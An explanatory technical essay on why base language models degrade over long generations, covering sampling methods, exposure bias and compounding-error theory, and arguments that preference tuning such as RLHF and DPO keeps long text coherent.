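# Why base language models go "off the rails" in long generations, and how RLHF is supposed to prevent it

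## Base models, sampling and preference tuning

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text. Developers first train it only to predict what comes next in a very large body of existing writing, which produces a base model. A base model can continue almost any passage, but over a long stretch it tends to repeat phrases, change the subject and accumulate invented facts. The chatbots that most people know are base models that have been trained further on example answers and usually also on people's judgements of which answers are better. The best-known way of training on such judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Some researchers have proposed that this further training keeps long answers from deteriorating in these ways, but also makes the model's writing less varied.

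### Tokens, log loss and entropy

Language models work on tokens, which are words or parts of words, though in English most are roughly words. Given some text, a model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Speech and Language Processing*, a university textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), uses the example "So long and thanks for". If the vocabulary had only four tokens, the probabilities might be 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that".

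To generate text, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. If it draws "all", the model's input becomes "So long and thanks for all", and the new probabilities are 0.77 for "the", 0.17 for "your", 0.04 for "our" and 0.02 for "of". The program repeats this until it draws a token that marks the end of the text or reaches a length limit. This is called autoregressive generation. The basic procedure never revises an earlier token, so if the program draws an odd word, the model bases its next prediction on text that includes it. The input also doesn't mark which words a person wrote and which the model produced.

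Two numbers describe the predictions, and much of the evidence on long texts depends on the gap between them. The first, log loss, measures the predictions against a real text. If the writer's next word was "all", the model's loss on that token is −ln 0.44, or 0.82 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If it was "that", the loss is −ln 0.08, or 2.53 nats. The log loss is the average over many tokens of real text, and lower is better. Many papers report its exponential, called perplexity.

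Entropy needs no real text. It measures how spread out the model's own probabilities are, by averaging the same negative logarithms with the probabilities themselves as weights:

0.44 × 0.82 + 0.33 × 1.11 + 0.15 × 1.90 + 0.08 × 2.53 ≈ 1.21 nats.

An entropy of 1.21 nats is equivalent to a choice among about 3.4 equally likely tokens. If writers use the four words at the rates the model gives, the average log loss is also 1.21. If they instead use all four equally often, the log loss rises to 1.59 while the entropy stays at 1.21, so the model is overconfident. Underconfidence is just as possible.

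### Choosing a token

Sampling directly from the model's probabilities works badly because the vocabulary has a long tail of unsuitable tokens. Each one is unlikely, but Jurafsky and Martin point out that their probabilities add up. For example, if 50,000 unsuitable tokens each had a probability of one in a million, about one sampled token in twenty would be unsuitable. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token instead, but it produces generic, often repetitive text, and the same text every time for a given prompt.

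Most systems use something in between. Truncation sampling here means any method that removes unlikely tokens or lowers their probabilities before the draw. One such method is lowering the temperature. The program divides the model's raw output scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities, so a temperature below 1 widens the gaps between likely and unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens. Top-p (or nucleus) sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. After either cut, the program scales up the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1.

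| Next token | Unmodified | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0.1 | Top-k, k = 2 | Top-p, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| the | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| your | 0.15 | 0.07 | under 0.01 | 0 | 0.16 |
| that | 0.08 | 0.02 | under 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Entropy (nats) | 1.21 | 0.93 | 0.19 | 0.68 | 1.02 |

The difference between top-k and top-p shows up at the next step, after "all", where the model is more certain. With k = 3, the program keeps three tokens at both steps, including "our" at 0.04. With p = 0.9, it keeps three at the first step but only two at the second, because their probabilities, 0.77 and 0.17, already add up to 0.94. *Text Generation*, a set of lecture slides by Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues (2024), lists this as a weakness of top-k, because a fixed k still lets in unlikely tokens when the model is nearly certain. The slides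 also give a sample from Mistral-7B at temperature 3, which flattens the probabilities. Even with only the 40 likeliest tokens allowed at each step, the text moves within a few lines from a professor on a phone to a planet and the time in Moscow.

So a bare report that base models loop, or ramble, is hard to interpret without the sampling settings. The same model can do either.

### From base model to tuned model

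Pretraining produces the base model. The training procedure takes a passage of real text, has the model predict each token from the ones before it, and adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) to make the true token more probable. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. After each prediction, the procedure discards the model's guess and continues from the true token, a method usually called teacher forcing (Jurafsky and Martin). Ordinary pretraining therefore never has the model continue from its own writing.

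The next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), still trains the model to predict each next token of finished text, but the text is now a collection of instructions and questions, each with a suitable response. People write many of these responses, and language models help to write others. Special markers usually show where the user's text ends and the response begins, so the model learns to give high probability to an answer after the response marker and to an end-of-text token once the answer is complete. SFT takes much less compute than pretraining.

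Preference tuning uses comparisons between answers. People can often tell which of two answers is better even if they could not write a good one themselves. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes how the company used RLHF, a form of preference tuning, to turn its base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Hired labelers wrote demonstrations for the SFT stage, then ranked several model outputs for the same prompt. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that predicts which output a labeler would prefer. Finally, the language model generated responses, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning adjusted the language model to produce higher-scoring responses. Unlike in SFT, the model trains on text it generated itself, and each score applies to a whole response. The labelers preferred the output of a tuned model with 1.3 billion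 parameters to that of GPT-3 with 175 billion. The tuned model had gone through both SFT and RLHF, so this comparison does not show how much each contributed.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same goal but does not use a separate reward model. It trains the model on pairs of responses to a prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. In its standard form, the pairs are fixed in advance, so the model does not generate new responses during training.

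Jurafsky and Martin now add a further stage to this sequence, reinforcement learning on problems with answers that a program can check, such as mathematics. Base models are changing too. Nathan Lambert says in the RLHF Book's *Lecture 1* that they are becoming more flexible because of better data mixtures and an extra stage called midtraining. A base model from 2026 may therefore behave more like an assistant than GPT-3 did in 2020, even without preference tuning.

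### Faithful continuation is not a fault

A base model given the single line "Why do leaves change colour in autumn?" may answer it, but an answer is only one plausible continuation. The line might also come from a school worksheet, in which case the next lines could be "Why do some trees stay green?" and "What does chlorophyll do?" If it is the title of a forum thread, a user name, a date and a reply may follow. If it is a line from an interview, the model might invent a botanist who gives a long reply, then write the interviewer's next question. Each of these is a good prediction, because documents of each kind exist and the prompt doesn't show which kind it belongs to.

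A base model may continue an instruction as if it were part of a document instead of carrying it out. *How language models are trained* (2026), a University of New Mexico teaching page, shows the results of four prompts run through the base version of Ministral-3-8B, a small model from Mistral AI. The instruction to list three causes of the First World War produced what looked like a page from a homework-help site, with user numbers and timestamps from 2013. The 2025 draft of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook reprints an early GPT example in which the model was asked to translate "The small dog" into French and continued with "The small dog crossed the road." In the Axios article *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, said of this kind of behaviour that GPT-3 was guessing a pattern as if the prompt were text "on a random webpage".

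A better prompt can be enough to fix this problem. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) suggests opening with "This is a 1000 word essay on" instead of asking the model to write one. *ListQA* (2026), a test of factual questions whose answers are lists, includes worked examples in the prompt for base models, because without them a tester could not tell whether a model lacked the knowledge or misunderstood the requested format. If reframing the prompt fixes the output, the model was continuing a different document from the one the user had in mind, not going off the rails.

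Degradation, by contrast, is text that moves away from anything people write, usually further the longer it runs. A rough test is whether a reader can pick out a page of the output from real pages of the same kind. The forum thread might pass, but a page that repeats one question forty times would not. The New Mexico page is too generous in grouping the repetition loops in its samples with the continued quiz sheets as characteristic of base models. Loops are characteristic, but they are not faithful to the training text. The loops in these samples are also partly due to the staff's choice of temperature 0.1, the setting that raises "all" from 0.44 to 0.95 in the table above.

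Some outputs are hard to classify as either drift or a fair imitation of the training data. In an example from a University of Washington (2026) course, a pretrained model answers "Four" to a question about two plus two, adds a remark about differentiating the number, and then switches to a passage in Chinese about the speed of light. Some scraped web pages also put unrelated questions next to each other, so this could be either. Telling which would take many samples and a comparison with how often human documents jump in the same way.

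### How long texts fail

Four kinds of degradation recur in the research. In the simplest, the text becomes steadily less coherent. Each sentence follows passably from the one before, but the tenth paragraph has little to do with the first, and eventually the sentences themselves stop making sense. In repetition loops, the text instead becomes too predictable. The model keeps producing the same words, or in milder cases the same train of thought in slightly different words, and every repeat makes another one more likely.

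Text can drift in topic or speaker and still be fluent. An essay on bridges becomes an essay on a city that has bridges, or a character who began as the doctor starts talking like the patient. Checking first whether the prompt set the topic or role is especially important with drift, because if it did not, the change may be ordinary continuation.

The remaining failure is that factual errors compound. A model writing a biography may give the wrong birth year, as human texts sometimes do. That year then becomes part of the input, and a continuation that fits it will put the person in the wrong school class and then in the wrong war. The account gets further from the facts even though each step is consistent with the text before it.

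### The claim under test

In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) call a base model a world model, because it has to represent the whole range of text that might follow a given opening, and a tuned model an agent model, because it has to get something done. They propose in their conclusion that an agent model might reshape its probabilities so that they no longer cover the full range, and that this keeps it from going "off the rails" as base models tend to. On this view, the loss of breadth comes from the need to plan rather than from poor training. A writer can plan a long text only if its own next steps are fairly predictable, so it has to give up many of the continuations that a good predictor of other people's text must keep open.

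Li and colleagues word the proposal cautiously and support it with comparisons of Llama 2 and OLMo models before and after tuning. Even if base models degrade with length, and tuned models degrade less and are narrower, the narrowness may not be what keeps the text coherent. For instance, a tuned model might stay coherent partly because SFT taught it to stop after a page, and be narrow because the labelers kept rewarding the same sort of answer.

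## Theoretical arguments that small errors grow as text gets longer

A base model that is nearly right about every token can still produce a bad page. Researchers have proposed several mathematical explanations. These differ in their definitions of an error, and even more in their assumptions about what happens after one.

### Independent errors

In the simplest argument, every token has the same probability e of being an error, errors at different steps are independent, and a single error ruins the text. The probability that a text of n tokens has no errors is then (1 − e)^n. With e = 0.001, this is about 0.37 for 1,000 tokens and below 0.01 for 5,000.

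People usually associate this argument with the computer scientist Yann LeCun. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) lists him among those who have speculated that growing error is a fundamental limitation of next-token prediction. Li and colleagues credit a version to Dziri and colleagues (2023), but they misstate the chance of an error in a text of ℓ tokens as 1 − P(error)^ℓ. If the error probability were 0.001, that formula would give a one-token text a 99.9% chance of containing an error. The correct expression is 1 − (1 − e)^ℓ, where e is the probability of an error at each token.

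Even if its assumptions hold, the argument doesn't rule out long error-free texts. For small e, (1 − e)^n is close to exp(−en), so the risk depends only on the error rate multiplied by the length. A model with a tenth of the error rate can therefore write ten times as much at the same risk. A 90% chance of an error-free 10,000-token text requires an error rate of about one in 100,000 tokens.

Independence is a strong assumption. A model could write 999 perfect texts out of 1,000 and fill the remaining one with nonsense from the first token to the last. Its average error rate per token would also be 0.001, but a text of any length would be error-free with probability 0.999. Real errors probably fall somewhere between these two cases. Much of the risk comes from choosing a name, a date or a method, and almost none from tokens that merely finish a word.

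Li and colleagues add that the actual error rate is likely to be much higher than the formula gives, because a model conditions on the errors it has already made. That is a reason to expect more errors after the first one, but it doesn't make the first one more likely, since the model has only error-free text to condition on until then.

The assumption that one error is fatal matters most. Suppose instead that a text goes from a sound state to a bad one with probability 0.001 per token and recovers with probability 0.05 per token, so that a bad stretch lasts 20 tokens on average. About 2% of texts are then in the bad state at token 1,000, and the share is the same at token 100,000. If texts never recover, 63% are in the bad state by token 1,000 and nearly all by token 10,000. Whether a text recovers depends on the error. It can usually carry on as before after an odd adjective, but a wrong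 step in a proof stays wrong unless a later sentence corrects it.

### Exposure bias

A model is pretrained on prefixes that people wrote but generates from prefixes that include its own output. This mismatch, called exposure bias, is one reason a model might fail to recover from an error. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) describes how one error could lead to more. An odd token makes the prefix unfamiliar, which makes the model's predictions worse, so its next token is more likely to be odd too.

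The mathematics comes from imitation learning, the field of training systems to copy an expert from recordings of the expert's actions. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains the system to predict the expert's action in each recorded situation. Arora and colleagues show that pretraining is behaviour cloning if we treat the text so far as the situation, the next token as the action and human writers as the expert. A well-known failure in this field is a self-driving car that drifts off the road. The recordings come from a driver who stayed in the lane, so they contain few examples of how to steer back into it.

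Suppose that a model makes an error once in 10,000 tokens while the preceding text looks human, and that every token after an error is bad. An error can fall anywhere in the text, so on average it spoils about half of it. A text ten times as long gives the model ten times as many chances to make an error, and each error spoils ten times as many tokens on average, so the expected number of bad tokens rises about a hundredfold.

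| Length of text | Expected bad tokens if every slip is permanent | Expected bad tokens if the model recovers at once |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 48 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 3,679 | 1 |

The last increase in the middle column is less than a hundredfold because 63% of texts have gone bad by token 10,000, and each text can go bad only once.

Ross and Bagnell (2010) worked out this worst case for imitation learning in general. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) restates their result that total error can grow with the square of the length, and that a problem with only three possible situations is enough to reach that rate. Arora and colleagues apply the result to text. If a model's average error per token on human prefixes is ε, its total error over T tokens of its own lies between Tε, when errors don't accumulate, and T²ε. For ε = 0.0001 and T =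 1,000, the total is between 0.1 and 100. Perplexity on human text reflects only ε, so two models with the same perplexity could be at opposite ends of the range. The upper bound isn't fully established for language, because the original proof requires a limit on the error from a single step, and Arora and colleagues measure error with log loss, which has no upper limit.

Arora and colleagues also tried to measure where a real model falls in this range. They had a 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2 continue 20,000 Wikipedia openings to a length of up to 512 tokens. Another GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles, stood in for the original writers, because there is no record of how they would have continued the model's text. The total error grew faster than the text, at a rate they describe as near-quadratic. With ordinary sampling, the model accumulated 39% more error than it would have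 without compounding, and with greedy decoding 61% more. In the worst case, the error at that length would be roughly 500 times what it would be without compounding. The results therefore support the existence of compounding, but they put the total error much nearer to Tε than to T²ε. These measurements are also uncertain because the stand-in may have the same trouble with unfamiliar prefixes as the model it evaluates. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have questioned whether exposure bias has much effect on generated text at all.

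### When next-token training avoids the growth

Ross and Bagnell's analysis counts the steps at which the copy disagrees with the expert. Foster and colleagues analysed training with log loss, which developers use to train language models, and reached a more favourable result. They start from the fact that the log losses of a text's tokens add up to the negative log probability of the whole text. A model that minimises this sum is therefore fitting the distribution of whole texts, even though it predicts one token at a time.

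The squared Hellinger distance measures the fit. It is 0 when two distributions are identical and 2 when they have no texts in common. If training picks the best of N candidate models using n texts, then with probability at least 1 − δ the squared distance is at most 2 ln(N/δ)/n. The length of the texts doesn't appear in this formula. For example, if ln(N/δ) is 1,000 and there are a million training texts, the squared distance is at most 0.002. On any quality score from 0 to 1, the model's texts then average at most 0.045 below human ones, whether they are 100 tokens long or 100,000.

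This guarantee holds only if one of the candidates matches human writing exactly. The training texts must also be as long as the texts the model will write, so the guarantee doesn't cover a model that trains on short web pages and then writes a novel. Finally, the number of candidates must not grow with text length. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, help meet this last condition because they use the same parameters at every position.

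The guarantee may be useless for a large model anyway. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, they can encode N different models, where ln N is about 4.5 trillion. If the average training text had 1,000 tokens, the 15 trillion training tokens would make up 15 billion texts, and the formula would give an upper limit of about 600 on a quantity that can't exceed 2. This count is crude, and trained networks usually do far better than such counts suggest, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

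The result above applies when a whole text gets one score with a fixed maximum. If every token can earn or lose a point instead, the expected loss over a text can grow in proportion to its length. Keeping that total constant for texts ten times as long takes about ten times as many training examples if the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, but it can take about 100 times as many if the expert varies, as human writers do. This growth with the square of the length resembles Ross and Bagnell's result, except that here the average share of tokens that are bad doesn't rise with length.

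Foster and colleagues tested the theory by having neural networks copy other "expert" networks. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, the copy fell no further behind the expert as the episodes got longer. In the test closest to language, the networks had to close brackets of three kinds in the right order, and the gap between copy and expert widened with length. Foster and colleagues attribute this to longer sequences requiring a more complex expert, and therefore a larger set of candidate networks. Long documents may well resemble the bracket task, since a writer has to keep track of more open threads in a book than in a paragraph.

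The traditional remedy for compounding errors is to let the imitating model act, have the expert mark what it should have done in each situation it reached, and train the model on those corrections. Foster and colleagues prove that when the model can match the expert exactly and all steps share parameters, this method can't in general improve how error depends on length. It can still help with particular problems, and they construct some where it does.

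### When no model fits exactly

A model of limited size is unlikely to match all human writing exactly, and Rohatgi and colleagues show that length can then matter again. They construct cases in which some available model is within a squared distance ε² of the human texts, but log-loss training picks a different one. The squared distance of the chosen model grows in proportion to ε² times the length until it levels off. If ε² is 0.0001, that squared distance is on the order of 0.01 at 100 tokens and 0.1 at 1,000.

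This can happen because log loss heavily penalises very low probabilities. Suppose training could produce either of two models. Model A matches human writing perfectly except in old parish registers, which make up one text in 10,000. In those, it gives every token a thousandth of the right probability, which adds 0.0001 × ln 1,000, or about 0.0007 nats, to its average loss per token. Model B is slightly wrong everywhere, which adds 0.0005 nats per token. Training would favour B because its loss is lower. But given prompts in the same proportions, A would write 9,999 texts out of 10,000 just as a person would, at any length. B's small errors add up to 0.5 nats over 1,000 tokens and 5 nats over 10,000, by which point a statistical test could usually tell its texts from human ones.

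Rohatgi and colleagues prove that changing the loss can help only so much. In the worst case, any method that adds up a separate loss for each token ends up with a squared distance that exceeds the best model's by a factor proportional to the length. But the error in this proof is tiny even after multiplying by the length, because the best model's squared distance is only 2 to the power of minus the length. The candidate models in the proof also share no parameters between positions, unlike transformers. The case against ordinary log loss is stronger because its construction works with errors of a realistic size.

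The training data contains enough information to prevent this growth. Rohatgi and colleagues show that, for texts of any length, a statistical method called the ρ-estimator keeps the squared distance within a constant factor of the best model's, plus an error that shrinks as the data grows. The method compares the probabilities that candidate models give to whole texts and limits how much any one text can count, so a few unusual texts can't decide the outcome. However, it has to test each candidate against the strongest alternative, which makes it impractical for large networks. Under a standard assumption from cryptography, no fast algorithm can come close to the same guarantee, even for a much simpler class of models.

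Even with some misfit, Foster and colleagues' result still holds, with a small extra term, if the best model is close to human writing by a stricter measure called chi-squared divergence. Model A is far from human writing by that measure, because of the registers. Nobody knows how close real language models can come by either measure over whole documents, so we can't tell from the theory whether next-token training makes their errors compound.

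### A limit on entropy drift

Braverman and colleagues (2020) bounded how far a model's entropy, meaning its uncertainty about its own text, can move from its log loss on human text. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) restates the bound. If a model diverges from human text by ε, its entropy at step t can differ from its log loss by as much as ε + √(εt).

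Here ε is the Kullback–Leibler divergence per token, the part of the log loss that comes from the model's mistakes rather than the unpredictability of the text. Over t tokens, the divergence between the model's prefixes and human ones adds up to εt. A square root of this kind usually comes from applying Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in probability, to that total. The inequality limits the difference between any average over the model's prefixes and the same average over human prefixes, in proportion to the square root of εt.

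With ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.11 nats at the first token, 1.01 at token 100 and 3.17 at token 1,000. An increase of 3.17 nats would multiply the effective number of choices for the next token by about 24.

The formula is an upper bound on change in either direction, so entropy can rise, fall or stay constant without violating it. Cao and colleagues note that text with too much entropy tends to be incoherent and text with too little tends to be repetitive. Their measurements show entropy rising in base models, but this doesn't follow from the bound. The short form of the bound also omits a factor for the maximum possible entropy, which is about 11.5 nats with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, so the numbers above illustrate a rate of growth and aren't limits for any particular model.

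### Rare tokens

Cao and colleagues also propose a simple model of how a text might start to go wrong. Human language contains very many rare words, so a language model has to give each one some probability. Sooner or later it will produce one it has hardly seen, and it won't have learned what usually comes next.

In this model, training consists of counting m tokens. Generation then draws tokens at random from those seen in training until the text contains one that appeared only once. From then on, the generator permanently uses a "derailed" distribution with higher entropy. If the whole training text were "the cat and the dog and the old grey owl", five of its ten tokens would appear only once, so the probability q of derailing would be 0.5 at each step.

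The probability that the text has derailed by step t is 1 − (1 − q)^t, as in the independent-error argument, but here q comes from the training data instead of being assumed. While qt is small, the average entropy at step t rises by about qt times the extra entropy of the derailed state. The total excess entropy therefore grows roughly with the square of the text's length, as in the imitation-learning example with permanent slips.

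Cao and colleagues mainly ask how much more data would help. They assume that token frequencies follow a power law, in which the i-th most common token has a probability proportional to 1/i^α. Rare tokens make up more of the text when α is smaller. The tenth most common token is about 32 times rarer than the most common one when α = 1.5, but only ten times rarer when α = 1. For a large training set and an unlimited vocabulary, q is proportional to m^(1/α − 1).

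| α | Exponent, 1/α − 1 | Data needed to make derailing ten times rarer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.5 | 100 times as much |
| 1.5 | −0.33 | 1,000 times as much |
| 1.25 | −0.2 | 100,000 times as much |
| 1.11 | −0.1 | 10 billion times as much |

Cao and colleagues estimate α at 1.5 for a collection of programming solutions, 1.114 for short stories and 0.918 for Wikipedia text. If the model is right, more data should make generated code noticeably more stable but barely improve the stability of generated prose, because every increase in data adds new rare words along with more examples of the old ones.

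The formula holds only for α above 1, because with an unlimited vocabulary the probabilities otherwise can't sum to 1. Cao and colleagues nevertheless apply it to Wikipedia, where α is 0.918, and get an exponent of +0.089, which would mean that more data makes derailing more common. That is impossible in their own model, because the expected share of tokens seen once always falls as the training set grows. It is reasonable to conclude that improvement is slow for Wikipedia, but the formula can't give a rate.

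The model is also very far from a real language model. It ignores word order entirely and assumes that every rare token derails the text, although people often use rare names and stay coherent. Modern tokenisers split unusual words into common pieces, so few tokens are truly rare. Cao and colleagues suggest that the same reasoning applies to rare concepts, which is plausible but harder to check because there is no agreed way to count concepts. The model can explain rambling but not repetition loops, because its derailed state has high entropy by definition.

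### Self-delusion

The arguments so far assume an imperfect predictor. Ortega and colleagues (2021) describe how even a perfect predictor could go wrong by treating its own output as evidence about the world.

If half of all letters that begin "My test result came back" go on to report a positive result, a perfect predictor gives "positive" a probability of one half. If the people who write these letters report their results correctly 99 times in 100, a reader who sees "positive" in one should be 99% sure that the result was positive, because the writer had seen it. The predictor learns this pattern from human letters and applies it even when it has sampled the word "positive" itself. But that random choice had no connection to an actual test. If the letter is supposed to be about a real patient, the stated result still has only a one-half chance of being right, yet the rest of the letter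 will describe the treatment as though the result were certain.

The letter is wrong about this patient, but the error doesn't show up in the measures used in the preceding arguments. The model's letters have exactly the same distribution as human letters, so the Hellinger distance between them is zero, and their entropy matches the log loss. Self-delusion can therefore explain fluent invention and false statements that build on one another, but it doesn't explain why a text would become incoherent.

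The logical remedy is for the model to treat the tokens it wrote as actions, not observations. These tokens would still affect what should follow in the text, but they wouldn't change the model's estimate of the facts. A base model can't reliably make this distinction because its input doesn't mark which words are its own. The distinction hardly matters in fiction. A character who is a doctor in the first chapter should still be one in the tenth, and a model keeps this consistent by treating its own earlier words as settled. Doing so is harmful only when the text is about something outside the text that the model doesn't know.

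### What could tell these arguments apart

A proof can establish that errors may grow, and how fast they would grow under stated assumptions. Only measurement can show how often a real model makes errors, how often it recovers from them, and how closely it fits human writing. The arguments lead to different expectations about those measurements.

If exposure bias is the main cause of degradation, a model should predict much better after a page of human text than after a page of its own. If rare tokens are the cause, entropy should rise steadily from the start, and truncation sampling should prevent most of the rise by removing those tokens. Truncation would do little against self-delusion, because both answers in the test-result example are likely enough that it would keep them, and false statements could multiply without any rise in entropy. These arguments also apply to tuned models, which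 still write one token at a time and continue from their own words. If a tuned model's text takes longer to degrade, tuning must have made errors rarer, made recovery more likely, or kept the model to prefixes it handles well.

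## Theoretical arguments that rewarding whole responses keeps text coherent

Pretraining never has a model continue its own writing, and it scores each token without regard to how the text turns out. RLHF has the model write full responses and rewards each one as a whole, so it could plausibly make errors rarer or help the model recover from them.

One argument is that RLHF counters exposure bias because the model trains on its own mistakes. An essay on the Gwern website, *gpt 2 preference learning*, makes an early version of this argument. It adds that pretraining doesn't encourage a model to correct such weaknesses, since doing so wouldn't improve its predictions on a fixed set of texts. In RLHF, if the model tends to follow an odd token with ten lines of nonsense, those lines appear in training and get a low score.

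The reward also covers the whole response, so training lowers the probability of a token that looks harmless but usually leads to a bad ending.

Finally, responses have to end, and a model that learns to stop after 500 tokens cannot go wrong at token 3,000. If each token has a 0.1% chance of introducing a permanent error, 86% of 2,000-token texts will contain one, compared with 39% of 500-token texts. Stopping early does not make errors less likely in the first 500 tokens, though, so a fair comparison of base and tuned models needs texts of the same length.

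### The RLHF objective

Let y be a whole response to some prompt and r(y) its reward. The starting model, usually the one that SFT produced, gives the response probability π_ref(y), and the model in training gives it π(y). RLHF adjusts π to maximise

expected r(y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The second term is the KL penalty. KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the average of ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the responses that the model in training writes, and β sets the price of moving away from the starting model. The best possible solution is

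π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. The objective can be rewritten as β ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*). The first part is the same for every π, and the second part costs nothing only when π equals π*.

Suppose the starting model has three possible responses, two good and one derailed:

| Response | Reward | Starting model | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.1, with both good responses rewarded 1 |
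|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First good one | 1 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| Second good one | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| Derailed | 0 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.00001 | 0.000005 |

With β = 1, the derailed response still appears about one time in 25. With β = 0.1 it practically disappears, but the second good response also loses three quarters of its probability. This loss comes from the small difference in reward between the two good responses. In the last column, where their rewards are equal, the derailed response disappears and the good ones keep their original proportions.

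In principle, a reward that only separated coherent text from incoherent text would reduce variety very little. But real reward models also reflect small preferences. Developers usually fit them with the Bradley–Terry formula, in which people choose one response over another 55% of the time if its reward is 0.2 higher. With β = 0.1, the tuned model in the table writes the higher-reward response nine times as often as the other.

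By the same formula, obvious failures should need only mild pressure. If people chose the first good response over the derailed one 99 times in 100, their rewards would differ by 4.6. Even with β = 1, the derailed response's probability would then fall to about 0.001, while the second good response's would stay near 0.40.

### Tuning as selection

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the optimum as a Bayesian update. The starting model supplies the prior probability of each response, and exp(r(y)/β) acts as the evidence that the response is good. In his thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak (2024) extends this view to alignment in general, describing it as conditioning a pretrained model on evidence about what people prefer.

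On this view, tuning selects among texts that the starting model could already write. It can make a rare response common, but it can't produce one that had zero probability. Some of this selection is between kinds of text and is unrelated to degradation. Given the question about autumn leaves, a reward for helpfulness favours answers over worksheets and forum threads, so the model is less likely to change role halfway through.

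Selecting sound responses gets harder as they get longer. With the same one-in-a-thousand risk per token, only about 0.005% of 10,000-token responses stay sound. If sound responses earn 1, derailed ones earn 0 and β is 0.1, the optimal policy keeps derailment below 1% up to about 5,400 tokens, but at 10,000 tokens half of the responses derail. To keep the rate at 1%, the reward gap divided by β must grow by one for every additional thousand tokens. So even perfect training on this objective could only delay derailment, unless the reward gap also grew with length.

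Actual training rarely reaches the optimum, so the formula describes the direction of training better than its result. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit KL penalty often changes little compared with stopping training once the model has moved a set distance. At a given distance, the penalty can raise the reward model's score without improving the quality that the score is supposed to measure.

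### From a score to single tokens

A model that writes one token at a time can still produce the distribution π*. At each step, it has to multiply each token's probability under the starting model by the average of exp(r/β) over all the ways the starting model might finish the response after that token, then rescale the probabilities to sum to 1.

Suppose the next token is A with probability 0.9 or B with probability 0.1, and the starting model derails 5% of the time after A and 60% of the time after B. If coherent responses get a reward of 1, derailed ones get 0, and β = 0.1, then the probability of B in the optimal tuned model falls only to about 0.045. But the chance of derailing after B falls from 60% to less than 0.01%. The optimal model avoids risky tokens somewhat, but it mostly gets better at continuing from them.

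RLHF samples some responses and adjusts the model according to their scores, without calculating these averages. One score for a 1,000-token response doesn't show which token caused the trouble, so RLHF needs many responses to detect which tokens tend to precede bad endings.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, doubt that learning to recover from mistakes can explain the success of RLHF unless the model can delete what it wrote. Otherwise the model can only add to its text, so an error stays there, whereas a driver who leaves the lane can steer back into it. This objection is strong for factual errors but weaker for coherence, since a model can often continue sensibly after an odd word.

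### Which kinds of training the arguments cover

SFT and offline DPO also change how a model writes, but the arguments apply to them only in part.

| | SFT | Offline DPO | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains on text the model has just written | No | No | Yes |
| Judges whole responses | No | Yes | Yes |
| Teaches the model to stop | Yes, by example | If the preferred responses stop at a good point | If responses that stop at a good point score higher |

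DPO scores whole responses because it is derived from the same optimum. Solving the formula for the reward gives r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z. The Z terms cancel when we subtract the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. The difference then depends only on how much each response's probability has changed from the starting model's, so DPO needs no separate reward model.

Researchers call training on fixed responses offline, and training on samples from the current model online or on-policy. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that standard DPO is offline and the original RLHF is online. The fixed responses may be quite unlike the model's own. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) compared the two kinds of response on 2,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a collection of preference data. Each model usually gave a higher probability to its own response than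 to the fixed one, in 84.3% to 96.5% of comparisons depending on the model.

SFT and offline DPO don't show the model its current mistakes. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, concludes that offline preference methods usually reweight behaviour the model already has and offer little direct correction for situations that arise in its own writing. SFT and offline DPO might still improve coherence by making the first error less likely, settling what kind of document the model is writing, or teaching it to stop.

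### Whether fresh output helps

Swamy and colleagues point out that a reward model usually learns from the same human comparisons that DPO would use, so sampling new responses and scoring them adds no new information about what people want. They prove that RLHF and DPO give the same result, making on-policy sampling unnecessary, if the language model and the reward model can represent the same set of preferences and training finds the exact optimum.

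In practice, Swamy and colleagues found that online training worked better than offline training when they trained Pythia models to summarise posts. Both methods used the same SFT model, preference data, optimiser and settings. For the online version, they sampled 25 summaries per prompt, ranked them with a reward model, and ran DPO on the best and worst. When they varied the amount of data, online training from the SFT model beat offline training by a roughly constant 10 to 12 percentage points in win rate, as judged by GPT-4o.

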